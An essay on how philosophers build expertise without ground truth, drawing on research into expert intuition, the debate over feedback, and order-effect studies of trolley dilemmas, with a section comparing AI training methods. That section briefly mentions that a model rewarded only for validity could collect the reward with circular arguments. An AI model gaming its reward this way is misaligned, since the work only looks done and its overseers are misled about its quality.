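# How human philosophers acquire competence without ground truth

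## What competence and ground truth mean in philosophy

Philosophy is the study of very general questions about knowledge, reality, reasoning and value, such as what it takes to know something or whether anybody acts freely. Aspiring professional philosophers spend years reading, writing papers and defending them before teachers and fellow students. They take a doctorate and then publish in journals that other philosophers edit. Universities treat people who have done this as competent and employ them to train new philosophers. Yet almost none of the questions they study has an answer that anyone can look up. A philosopher can defend a theory of free will for a whole career without learning whether it is true, whereas a weather forecaster can check each forecast against the weather that follows.

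Without ground truth, it is hard to say how philosophers learn, since learning from mistakes ordinarily requires a way to find them. It is also hard to say what they have learned, because someone might become very good at arguing about free will without getting any closer to the right view of it.

### Ground truth and its near relatives

The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where it meant measurements taken on the ground to check data collected from a distance. In machine learning it now usually means the reference answers that developers use to train and test a program. In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that people construct all such answers by choosing the instruments, categories and experts. One of their examples is a well-known data set that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. The labels came from a field guide, and mushrooms of unknown edibility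 went into the poisonous class, so a program that reproduces the labels perfectly has learned the guide's classifications and that cautious rule.

A narrower sense of ground truth is more useful for thinking about philosophy. Here it means a verdict on whether an answer is right that does not depend on the opinions of the people in training or their teachers. For example, what a mushroom does to the person who eats it is ground truth, whereas its entry in a field guide is expert opinion, though presumably based on what happened to people who ate it.

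The narrower definition still involves human choices. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), scored almost 13 million forecasts of the chance of rain against readings from 734 American weather stations. They first had to decide what counted as rain. For two of the forecast providers they used measurable precipitation within a twelve-hour window, and for the third, within a whole day. Other windows would have produced other scores. But once the window is fixed, a forecaster's beliefs cannot change the gauge reading.

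Expert consensus differs from ground truth, though people easily confuse the two. The philosopher Theodore Bach, in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise* (2019), points out that a whole profession could agree that a theory is a success and still be wrong. Prizes and prestige don't establish that experts are right either, since astrologers also confer standing on one another. Consensus can be good evidence. Agreement among weather forecasters carries weight because each has a record of being right and wrong about the weather, but philosophers who agree have no comparable record.

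*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on how people label data for machine learning. It criticises the common practice of treating disagreement among labellers as noise and removing it by majority vote or a statistical model. Whether this practice is harmless depends on the question. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, where it is reasonable to assume one shared truth, from tasks such as judging whether a remark is toxic, where disagreement may reflect several coherent readings.

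It is not obvious which side of that division philosophy falls on. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, suspects that at least some of it, especially ethics, has no objectively correct answers. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he therefore uses the philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection as his standard. If he is right, some philosophical questions have no ground truth, and being reliable on them can only mean something like reaching the view that careful people would settle on. Many philosophers disagree with him, and because that dispute is itself philosophical, there is no ground truth to settle it either.

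Proof comes closer, because it shows by fixed rules that a conclusion follows from certain starting points, and everyone who applies the rules gets the same result. This is usually enough in mathematics, because mathematicians mostly want to know what follows from axioms they share. Philosophers also construct proofs, but they tend to disagree about the starting points.

Approval by a teacher is the weakest of these relatives, although students meet it most often. Bach imagines a quack who trains pupils to apply snake oil, correcting every slip clearly and at once. The pupils become excellent at following the rules of snake-oil medicine, but their patients get no better. A teacher's corrections carry information about the world only if the teacher already knows, or can recognise, what counts as success.

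### Argumentative skill and reliability about answers

The snake-oil pupils have one kind of competence but lack another, and philosophical competence divides in a similar way. Argumentative skill is the ability to find flaws, draw distinctions, build valid arguments and see what a claim commits one to. Reliability about answers is the tendency to reach true conclusions on philosophical questions. Bach makes nearly the same distinction between "procedural" and "content" expertise, and counts knowledge of the history of philosophy as procedural. He thinks trained philosophers plainly have procedural expertise, because teachers can tell whether a student has used the tools correctly. But two philosophers with about equal command of the tools can hold contradictory theories, and at least one of them must then be wrong, so this skill isn't sufficient for being right.

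Some philosophers would claim only skill in handling positions and arguments. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2007), described asking professors and graduate students at a philosophy conference what they were experts at. They largely accepted that they were experts at describing accurately what other philosophers have thought and at checking arguments for validity and consistency. Nobody claimed that the profession was good at finding true answers. This is an anecdote from one conference, and the respondents may have underrated themselves out of modesty. Licon argues similarly that philosophers are often experts on the positions others hold and on the literature, but not on matters such as the nature of mind or causation themselves.

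How far skill and reliability come apart varies from one occupation to another, as four cases show.

A weather forecaster's reliability can be measured. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability given for rain and *x* is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, however well the forecaster explains the weather. In the data of Bickel and colleagues, rain fell in about 22 percent of the twelve-hour windows. Someone who always said "22 percent" would be well calibrated, because rain would follow 22 percent of those forecasts, and would score about 0.17 while knowing nothing about any particular day. To do better, a forecaster has to tell wet days from dry ones. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy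 and Winkler, 1977) found that forecasters in American programmes could produce trustworthy probabilities.

The two kinds of competence nearly coincide in a mathematician, since a valid proof from accepted axioms establishes the theorem. But an outsider may be unable to recognize either a valid proof or a competent mathematician. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen admits that he could not tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. A verdict can therefore be independent of opinion even if only specialists can understand it.

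A literary critic's competence is harder to judge. People can recognise some of the skill involved, because other critics can catch a misquotation or an anachronism, and a good critic can show readers a pattern in a poem that they had missed. But none of this settles whether the poem is any good. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if only experts can judge its experts and it has no links to another field with a test that outsiders can understand. Few people can follow particle physics, but it is not an island, because nuclear engineers rely on it and outsiders can see that their reactors run. Nothing comparable depends on a jazz critic's judgments. Nguyen thinks aesthetics and morality are likely islands, and perhaps philosophy as well.

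Philosophers can check the steps of an argument much as mathematicians check a proof, but they have mostly only each other's judgment to test its conclusion. Critics also lack an independent test, but they can perhaps accept that good criticism is simply whatever cultivated readers come to approve. The lack of a test is more serious for philosophers who say that the mind is physical, or that numbers exist, because they usually mean that this is true whatever philosophers think.

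### The checks that philosophy does have

Validity is the most exact constraint on what philosophers can say. An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. Suppose somebody argues that people act freely only if they could have acted otherwise, that nobody could ever have acted otherwise, and that therefore nobody acts freely. This argument is valid, so its two premises and the denial of its conclusion cannot all be true. A reader can consistently give up free will, reject the claim that freedom requires alternatives, or insist that people often could have acted otherwise. In general, a reader can respond to a valid argument with *n* premises in *n* + 1 ways, by accepting the conclusion or by rejecting one of the premises, and most of the philosophical work is in choosing among them.

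Consistency is the same test applied to all of a person's views together. It is a real constraint, because views on knowledge, mind and ethics affect one another in ways that are easy to overlook, and an inconsistent set of views must contain an error. But a consistent set can be entirely false, and two rival theories can each be consistent although at most one of them is true.

Fit with established science rules out more. A conflict with what is known about the eye would count against a theory of perception, and Bach mentions proposals to test theories of reference, which concern how words pick out things, against data on how people actually use words. *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025) summarises the advice of Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, that philosophers should build formal models that yield testable predictions wherever they can, and accept constraints from other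 disciplines. But most competing philosophical theories make the same predictions. Bach's example is the dispute over whether the mind is physical. The two sides need not expect different things to happen. They disagree about which of the available facts matter and what those facts support. One side cites the record of scientific explanation, and the other cites what it is possible to imagine.

All three checks rule out positions, but on the big questions they usually leave several, and philosophers still disagree. How much that disagreement proves is a separate question.

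### Four questions about a feedback loop

A feedback loop is a cycle in which someone produces work, receives a verdict on it and adjusts. Loops differ a great deal in what they can teach, and four questions reveal most of the difference.

- How soon does the verdict arrive? A person who hears it years later has usually forgotten the reasoning that it bears on, and has had few chances to try again.
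- How exactly does it locate the error? "Your third step does not follow" is of more use than "rejected".
- What quality does it track? A verdict may respond to truth, or to validity, clarity, novelty, or agreement with whoever gives it.
- How independent is the judge of the person judged? Judges who share the learner's training are likely to share the learner's blind spots.

Even the forecaster's feedback loop is bad at locating errors, although the gauge gives a reading within a day or so, measures only rain, and is wholly independent. A wet day after a forecast of 30 percent is not by itself evidence of a mistake, because three in ten such days should be wet. Only a long run of forecasts reveals a fault, and the forecaster must still work out which part of the reasoning caused it.

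A competent logician can often tell within minutes whether an argument is valid and point to any faulty step, and another logician would agree. This check shows only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Philosophers therefore get good feedback on an important part of argumentative skill, but it is doubtful whether they get enough feedback on whether their answers are right. Some critics of the profession think this is fatal to philosophers' claim to expertise, because they think expertise requires direct feedback, which means learning clearly, reliably and promptly, from the world or from fixed rules, whether one was right.

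Independence is the easiest of the four to overestimate. Nguyen describes how someone with a flawed moral sense who looks carefully and in good faith for a wise adviser will still tend to pick one with the same flaw, whose agreement then reinforces it. A philosophy student looking for a supervisor with sound views on ethics runs the same risk, because the student judges soundness by their own views.

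### Three ways of training AI systems

The same questions apply to AI systems, which also learn from verdicts on what they produce. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers that the model's behaviour depends on. Developers train models in three main ways, often one after another on the same model.

Language model training begins with imitation. The model receives a passage of existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. This feedback is immediate and exact to the word, but it measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, whether or not they were right. There is plenty of philosophical text, and a model can learn from it how a defender of free will argues and how an opponent replies. Because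 the choice of text matters, Carlsmith proposes collecting examples of very good philosophical reasoning, especially ones in which somebody has to extend a concept to a new case in practice, which academic papers seldom contain.

Judges provide a different signal by saying which of a model's answers they prefer. Training then pushes the model towards answers of that kind by teaching it to increase a score, called the reward. Developers commonly train a second model to predict the judges' preferences, so that nobody has to read every answer, or they use another AI system as the judge from the start. The choice of judges matters. Högberg and colleagues cite a well-known project in which 40 contractors supplied the judgments for a version of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The project's own researchers warned that these contractors did not represent the model's future users. AI judges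 raise a worry about independence, and Munir and colleagues describe the danger of a closed circle in which models learn from data that earlier models have approved. Judges can provide a reward for philosophy, as for anything on which they can have an opinion, but this reward has the same weakness as a teacher's approval.

Automatic checks replace the judge with a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests, compares a numerical answer with the known one, or verifies a formal proof line by line. People still write the tests, and may write them badly, but the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the particular answer. Each check also takes little effort, so a model can go through the cycle an enormous number of times.

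Philosophy gets little of this, because nobody can write a program that judges whether an essay on free will is correct. A program can check narrower things, such as whether a quotation is accurate, or whether an argument is valid once somebody has translated it into logical notation. But a model rewarded for validity alone could earn its reward with circular arguments like "Nobody acts freely, therefore nobody acts freely", which is valid. Carlsmith hopes for some help from related abilities that are easier to train, among them logic, mathematics and the calibration that good forecasters have. He also compares philosophy with speculation about the distant future, where the answers come too late to be useful but people can at least practise on shorter forecasts and grade those. The question about free will has no short-range version that could be graded in this way.

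## The argument that expertise needs direct feedback

Philosophers often test a theory by imagining a case and judging it. On one theory, people may do whatever they like as long as they do not harm other humans and are unlikely to harm themselves irreparably. The philosopher Richard Sylvan challenged this theory by imagining the last person alive, who sets about painlessly destroying every remaining animal and plant. The theory permits this, but Sylvan expected his readers to judge it wrong. Philosophers call a judgment like this an intuition if the person making it does not consciously infer it from a theory. *Why Don't Philosophers Do Their Intuition Practice?* (Andow 2018) uses Sylvan's case to illustrate the "method of cases", the practice of treating such judgments as evidence. Theories that rest on unreliable intuitions are unreliable too.

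In the early 2000s, experimental philosophers began asking ordinary people to judge imaginary cases. They reported that the answers shifted with things that should make no difference, such as the order of the cases. They also reported differences between demographic groups, some of which later failed to replicate. Several philosophers responded with the expertise defence. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and these philosophers argued that their mistakes no more count against trained philosophers than a beginner's chess blunders count against a grandmaster.

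The expertise defence relies on the empirical claim that training protects philosophers from such mistakes. Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and Alexander (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, looked to the psychology of expertise for support for this claim. They considered three things that training might provide: better concepts for sorting cases, command of established theories, and practical skill with hypothetical situations. They found no good reason to think that any of these protects philosophers from the mistakes. Such arguments are called the developmental challenge, because they concern how expertise develops.

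### Clarke's two premises

Clarke (2013), in *Intuitions as Evidence, Philosophical Expertise and the Developmental Challenge*, gave the challenge its sharpest form. Put slightly more plainly than in the original, it runs:

1. In all of the many fields that researchers have examined where professionals acquired accurate intuitions, the professionals had clear, reliable and timely feedback with which to improve them.
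2. Philosophers have no such feedback on their intuitions.
3. Therefore, it is very unlikely that professional philosophers have developed accurate intuitions.

Clarke illustrates the second premise with a nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack. She can ask other nurses whether they agree, but she will also soon find out whether she was right. Over many patients, she can learn which of her hunches to trust. A philosopher judging whether someone knows something can only check with colleagues. Suppose someone glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time, and the philosopher judges that this person does not know the time. Other philosophers may well agree, but nothing that later happens to the person could show that they are all wrong.

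The argument is inductive. It generalises from fields where researchers can measure accuracy to one where they cannot, so its conclusion could be false even if its premises are true. Clarke concludes that philosophers' intuitions are probably inaccurate, and recommends that philosophers stop appealing to intuitions as evidence. Weinberg and colleagues make the weaker claim that nobody has shown philosophers' intuitions to be better than other people's.

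### The research on expert performance

Psychologists once disagreed about whether experts perform well. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) traced much of the disagreement to the fields each camp had studied. Decision-making researchers had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied experts who deal with static things, such as physicists.

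Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), cite Shanteau's two lists of professions. Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were good at some tasks and bad at others.

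Researchers measured performance in several ways and did not always compare experts with novices. In the table below, the result for weather forecasters comes from *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997). The result for radiologists comes from a 1991 review by the decision researchers Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson, which Hambrick (1998) summarises. Kahneman and Klein report the other results.

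| Who made the judgments | What researchers checked them against | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players | Games won and lost against rated opponents | Other players | Ratings separate strong players from weak ones |
| Fire commanders | Colleagues' opinions, and results such as the damage a fire did | Other commanders | Colleagues could pick out the best |
| Weather forecasters | Actual temperature and precipitation | A forecasting model in regular use, and a simple statistical formula | Better than the model, about equal to the formula |
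| Political experts | Later events | Untrained newspaper readers | No better at long-range forecasts |
| Radiologists | Lesions in abnormal lungs | Advanced medical students | No better |
| Mostly clinicians, in 136 studies | Outcomes such as suicide attempts, job turnover and throat infections | Mechanical formulas | Formulas better in 63 studies, clinicians in 8, no clear difference in 65 |

The political experts took part in a project that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran for almost twenty years. Each expert rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, according to *Expert Political judgment*, an online summary of Tetlock's book of the same name. The outcomes might be, for example, that a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election.

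Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, and Klein had studied the successes of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain regular signs of what is going on or what will happen next, and people must be able to learn those signs through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Both conditions hold in chess, where a master learns to recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. They also held for a group of nurses in intensive care for newborns, who could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, but when researchers asked about particular incidents, they found that the nurses were using some signs not yet in the medical literature, a few of them the opposite of the signs in adults.

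These two conditions make Clarke's first premise harder to interpret, because feedback tends to be good where the environment is predictable. Kahneman and Klein think that long-range political forecasting fails because history on that scale is too complex to predict. If they are right, Tetlock's experts would have failed even with prompt feedback, so their failure isn't clear evidence that a lack of feedback prevents expertise. Shanteau's successful fields also tend to have repetitive tasks and problems that can be broken into parts, so it is hard to isolate the effect of feedback by comparing fields.

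Feedback can also do harm. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback leads people to accurate beliefs and "wicked" if it misleads them. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands in between, he gave them the disease. The feedback was prompt and clear, and it always seemed to confirm his hunches. A philosophy student who wins approval by matching the intuitions of one department could be misled in a similar way.

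Feeling certain doesn't help people tell the two kinds of environment apart. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

The review by Camerer and Johnson also complicates the challenge. Hambrick reports that in some kinds of clinical assessment, professionals and graduate students both did better than novices, but the professionals did no better than the students. Since training improved prediction even though later years of practice did not, people can apparently learn something useful in a field where their own work gives them poor feedback. The most likely explanation is that teachers can pass on what earlier researchers learned by checking outcomes.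 Philosophy teachers can pass on arguments and distinctions, but they have no comparable set of answers that have been checked in this way.

### Not knowing which judgments were right

Jesper Ryberg, in a 2013 paper on moral intuitions that Bach quotes, argues that moral philosophy lacks a "quality parameter", meaning a clear mark of success, such as victory in chess or valid proof in mathematics. A moral philosopher may have judged hundreds of cases, but cannot tell which judgments were correct, and so has no record to learn from. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* suggests that moral expertise may be of a different type from expertise in chess or mathematics. Even if so, someone acquiring it would still need some way to discover mistakes.

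Bach extends Ryberg's point from intuitions to theories, and makes it exact. Let *E* be the claim that trained philosophers produce more accurate theories than novices, *F* the claim that they get enough direct feedback, and *S* the claim that they can recognise an accurate theory when they see one. The sceptical argument is then:

*E* → *F*, *F* → *S*, not *S*; therefore not *E*.

The step from *F* to *S* holds because people cannot learn from a signal that neither they nor a teacher can interpret. A chess player who mistook being checkmated for winning would never improve, however many games they played. In this respect philosophers are worse off than the professionals on Shanteau's list of poor performers. An official who recommends parole may not hear for years that the prisoner has reoffended, but knows that reoffending would mean the prediction was wrong. Two philosophers who disagree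 about the mind often cannot agree on what would show that either is wrong.

Bach accepts that the argument is valid but doubts the premise that philosophers lack *S*. He thinks people believe this premise because philosophers disagree so much, and a profession that disagrees cannot collectively know which theories are right, though individual members might still know. Similarly, the community of jazz musicians cannot play the flute, but some of its members play it very well. Perhaps a minority of philosophers can recognise good theories. If so, Bach says, philosophers will on average have more accurate theories than novices.

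That last step needs a further assumption about the majority. Suppose novices get a yes-or-no question right half the time, and 30 percent of philosophers get it right 80 percent of the time. If the other philosophers are right 40 percent of the time, the profession averages 52 percent and beats the novices. If the others are right 35 percent of the time, the average falls to 48.5 percent. Training could make people worse than novices, and Bach himself mentions graduate programmes that focus narrowly on a misguided line of research. A student would also need to know which philosophers belonged to the reliable minority, and the comparison with jazz doesn't help with that, because anyone can hear who plays the flute.

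### Whether philosophy resembles the fields that psychologists studied

Bach answers Clarke most fully in a companion paper, *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status...*, with three objections to drawing conclusions about philosophy from studies of nurses and stockbrokers.

One problem with the argument is that the studies cover a narrow range of tasks. The experts predicted events, intervened to change them, or sorted things into categories that somebody else had fixed. One line of research that Clarke relies on used a card-sorting game. The player tries to guess the experimenter's rule, such as "blue triangles go to the left", and hears "correct" or "incorrect" after each card. Without this feedback, players struggle to find the rule. According to Bach, philosophers are mostly doing something else, which is working out what the categories should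 be and how they fit together. For example, psychological egoists hold that people ultimately act only for their own benefit. They know that soldiers sometimes throw themselves on grenades, and they make the same predictions about this as their opponents do, but they disagree about how to explain it.

This is a reasonable defence of theory-building, but a weaker one of intuitions, which were Clarke's target. Deciding whether the person with the stopped clock has knowledge means putting a case into a category, much as the card player does, but with no experimenter to point out mistakes. If psychologists have not studied theory-building in fields like philosophy, their results give no reason to think that philosophers are good at it either.

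Bach also objects that many of the disappointing experts were outperformed by a formula, not by novices. In Pennsylvania, prison staff, a case analyst, an interviewer and finally the parole board each considered whether to release a prisoner. Their combined judgment predicted reoffending less well than a formula based only on previous convictions, type of offence and violations of prison rules. But somebody first had to realise that these three things mattered. In another study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each biopsy and rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistician's formula that combined the recorded features did. Philosophers' work is closer to choosing which factors to consider than to combining them, and nobody has a formula that could answer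 questions about free will better than philosophers do.

The objection is sound for the comparisons with formulas, which include all 136 of the clinical studies. It doesn't explain away the political experts' poor results, because they failed to beat newspaper readers. The Hodgkin's study is also less encouraging for philosophers than it seems. Researchers could tell that the doctors had recorded the right features only by comparing those features with when the patients died. Observers have no comparable way to tell whether a philosopher has picked out the right features of free will.

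Finally, Bach lists skills that experts seem to acquire without much direct feedback. One is knowing what to look for, and another is the habit of noticing deep similarities. A student given a probability problem about the sale of crude oil may recall an unhelpful problem about the density of crude oil, or a problem about soil erosion that has the same mathematical structure. Experts more often recall problems with the same structure. Psychologists have found that people pick up this habit by comparing examples, even without being told whether they are right. Stock analysts, who get poor feedback, beat novices partly because they better understand what an unusual event, such as the death of a chief executive, means for a company. Bach thinks philosophers gain in the same way from handling strange cases.

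He also mentions fire commanders, who rehearse a plan in imagination before giving the order. They are a poor example of learning without direct feedback, since they soon see whether the fire goes out. The evidence about structure and unusual events is better, but it is mostly evidence of argumentative skill. Someone who sees that a puzzle about personal identity has the same form as one about ships has learned something valuable, but may still give both puzzles the same wrong answer. Bach acknowledges that spotting a similarity doesn't help if the claim the expert transfers from one case to the other is false.

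### Theoretical virtues as feedback

These objections weaken the case against philosophers but don't explain how they could learn what is true, so Bach also proposes that philosophers get feedback on a theory from the theoretical virtues it has or lacks. These virtues are features such as simplicity, coherence and unifying power that people take to count in favour of a theory.

Bach's example is the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of functions. Very roughly, the function of a thing is whatever its ancestors did that helps explain why there are more of its kind. Livers exist because earlier livers cleaned the blood, and beavers slap the water with their tails because earlier slaps warned other beavers of danger. The account also covers car headlights and, more controversially, beliefs, and it treats a false belief as a kind of malfunction. Bach thinks rival accounts need awkward additions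 to deal with false beliefs, and he takes the breadth and simplicity of Millikan's account as signs that she has found a real pattern.

Bach explains how people learn to read such signs by starting with ordinary life. Everyone builds theories, about how the mice are getting into the basement or how the children will turn out, and sees many of them succeed or fail. Over the years, this direct feedback gives people a feel for what successful theories are like, though they usually can't describe it. Philosophers who then master the theories and problems of their own subject can apply this feel to them, even on questions where they get no direct feedback.

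This signal is quick, and it can be precise, because an awkward addition to a theory shows where the theory is weak. But a coherent theory can be false, and Bach assumes without argument that the virtues indicate truth.

Let *a* be the proportion of true theories that have some virtue, and *b* the proportion of false theories that have it. Learning that a theory has the virtue multiplies the odds that it is true by *a*/*b*. If the odds were even to begin with, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, they become three to two, a probability of 60 percent. If *a* and *b* are equal, the virtue gives no information about whether the theory is true. People can estimate the ratio for theories about mice, because they eventually find out which theories were true, but for theories about functions or free will they have to assume that the ratio is the same.

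L. A. Paul, whom Bach cites, argues that if simplicity is a guide to truth in science, it should be one in metaphysics too. But scientists also test their simple theories, and discard many of them. Bach says the lack of explanatory success of Aristotle's category of things beyond the moon's orbit was a clear sign that it picked out nothing real. The sign can't have been very clear at the time, because the category was part of a picture of the universe that educated people found orderly and satisfying for well over a thousand years, and that observation did much to overturn.

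A further reason for caution is that people's confidence in a judgment often depends much more on how consistent their information is than on how good it is, as the psychologists Kahneman and Klein note. Camerer and Johnson describe a woman who hallucinated a raven beside her husband's head and said it reminded her of Edgar Allan Poe's poem. A clinical psychologist concluded that she fantasised about dying or leaving her husband, like the lost Lenore of the poem. This interpretation is coherent but has very little evidence behind it. Even an astrologer can reason carefully about a horoscope, and Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn in general against using a style of reasoning as the standard of expertise.

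So the virtues give philosophers feedback on whether a theory is well made, and perhaps some evidence that it is true, though nobody knows how much. Philosophers also disagree about which theories have the virtues, including whether Millikan's is better than its rivals. Bach observes that if people could spell out how they recognise a good theory, a computer could do it for them and settle the disputes. Attempts at this include ECHO, a 1989 program by the philosopher Paul Thagard that measures how well hypotheses explain the evidence and fit together. Developers could in principle use such a score as a reward in training an AI system. The system would then learn to produce coherent theories, but they would be no more likely to be true than coherent theories in general.

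### Who has to produce the evidence

In *Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof* (2011), Timothy Williamson argues that the burden of proof is on the critics, so his reply to the challenge does not depend on finding such a signal. The critics want philosophers to distrust an established method, and their first experiments tested people without philosophical training. Training generally improves performance in an academic discipline, so it is reasonable to expect the same of philosophy until someone shows otherwise.

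Williamson and others add that philosophers' intuitions need only be better than other people's, and can still have some of the same weaknesses. Chess masters have such weaknesses too. A master who has just solved a similar-looking problem may think of the old solution and miss a better one, but still understands chess better than a beginner does.

Clarke puts the burden of proof on those who say that philosophers have reliable intuitions. Every philosopher was once a non-philosopher, so they are claiming that training transformed philosophers, and they should be able to explain how. Weinberg and colleagues argue against taking this transformation on trust, because the leading figures in nearly every field believe that its practitioners get enough feedback to become good, and psychologists have shown that this belief is wrong in several respected fields.

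Both sides have a point, because they are answering somewhat different questions. Philosophers can reasonably keep using their method until they find evidence against it. But an outsider deciding how far to trust a philosopher's judgment about a case needs evidence that the judgment is reliable, and settling who has the burden of proof does not provide that evidence.

Andow draws a different kind of evidence from what philosophers do. If experience improves their intuitions, deliberate practice should improve them further, just as it helps musicians and mathematicians. Textbooks could include banks of imaginary cases for students to judge every evening, without applying a theory or writing an essay. Philosophers do nothing like this, and Andow suspects most would find the idea bizarre.

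He considers several excuses, such as that philosophers get enough practice in their ordinary work or have better uses for their time. He replies that this would be a strange attitude in people who regard intuitions as one of their main sources of evidence. Anyone who offers these excuses also accepts that practice would help if there were time for it, and he doubts that most philosophers believe this. He suspects that, whatever they say in defending their expertise, they do not really think training improves intuitions. Many may even prefer untutored ones. When first-year students give unexpected answers, their teachers tend to think that the students have misread the case, and seldom that they have poor intuitions.

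A simpler explanation, which Andow does not discuss at any length, is that philosophers don't practise because exercises are useful when they come with answers, and nobody could supply the answers to exercises on intuitions. Andow grants that feedback on intuitions is slow and ambiguous, and infers that philosophers need more practice than other people to make up for it. But practice without correction may only make habits firmer, including bad ones. If this is why philosophers don't practise, their reluctance is little evidence of what they privately believe, and it further supports the difficulty that Ryberg described. Andow thinks that Ryberg goes too far. He expects philosophers to improve somewhat, though much less than weather forecasters, because they consider many more cases than novices do and hear whether others agree.

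### What the challenge establishes

The challenge barely applies to argumentative skill. Philosophy students get prompt feedback on much of it, based on fixed rules, so they learn this skill in an environment that is fairly kind by the standards of the research Clarke relies on. We should therefore expect them to become good at it.

Some professions appear on both of Shanteau's lists, which suggests how this skill could exist alongside poor judgment about answers. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being expert at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they think this is the usual pattern. An auditor, for example, may be expert with firm figures such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at noticing signs of fraud. People find it hard to tell where their own expertise stops, because success at one task makes them confident about related ones. A philosopher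 who is usually right about whether an argument is valid could easily become overconfident about whether its premises are true.

The challenge supports Weinberg and colleagues' cautious conclusion about the reliability of philosophers' answers better than it supports Clarke's. Chess masters and weather forecasters became reliable in conditions that philosophers do not have, so their success is no reason to expect the same of philosophers. Clarke's stronger claim, that philosophers' intuitions are very probably inaccurate, needs more support, because researchers have not separated the effect of feedback from that of a predictable environment and have seldom studied tasks like those of philosophy. They can, however, test part of the claim by checking whether the order of cases sways philosophers as it sways undergraduates.

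## Whether training makes philosophers more competent

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) ran this check with moral dilemmas. They presented 17 dilemmas in different orders to 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 non-academics, according to In-Mind's *Never fear, a moral expert is here*.

Some of the dilemmas were versions of the trolley problem. In the version called Push, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can stop it only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it, which kills him. In Switch, the bystander can divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. Many people judge Push to be worse. One reason they could give is the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them.

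The order in which a person reads the two cases has no bearing on whether they are morally equivalent, but it affected philosophers' judgments. Schwitzgebel (2015) recounts in a blog post that 73 percent of the philosophers who read Push first rated the cases equally, compared with 54 percent of those who read Switch first. Later in the questionnaire, 46 percent of the Push-first group endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, compared with 62 percent of the Switch-first group. Some philosophers apparently chose a general principle to fit judgments they would have made differently if they had read the cases in the other order. The order effects were about as large in philosophers as in the other two groups, and no smaller in ethicists.

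### The search for a level of expertise that helps

Three years later, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported a study that was better able to detect any effect of expertise. They recruited through American university departments and kept only respondents with graduate degrees, 497 in philosophy (nearly all doctorates) and 921 in other subjects.

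Every participant judged Switch and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever and the victim falls through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. Half of the participants were in a "reflection" condition. They were asked to think of arguments on both sides and to consider how they would respond to variants of the case or to other ways of describing it, and they had to wait 15 seconds before seeing the question. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

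Order affected Switch most. Its average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of Push barely changed. People who saw Push or Drop first seem to have judged it harshly and then matched their rating of Switch to it. When Switch was paired with Push, 24 percent of all respondents rated the two equally if Switch came first, and 45 percent did if it came second. When Switch was paired with Drop, the figures were 46 and 70 percent.

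The order effect did not differ significantly between philosophers and other academics, although there was a weak trend towards a smaller effect in philosophers. Reflection made people less likely to treat the cases as equivalent, whatever the order, but it did not reduce the order effect.

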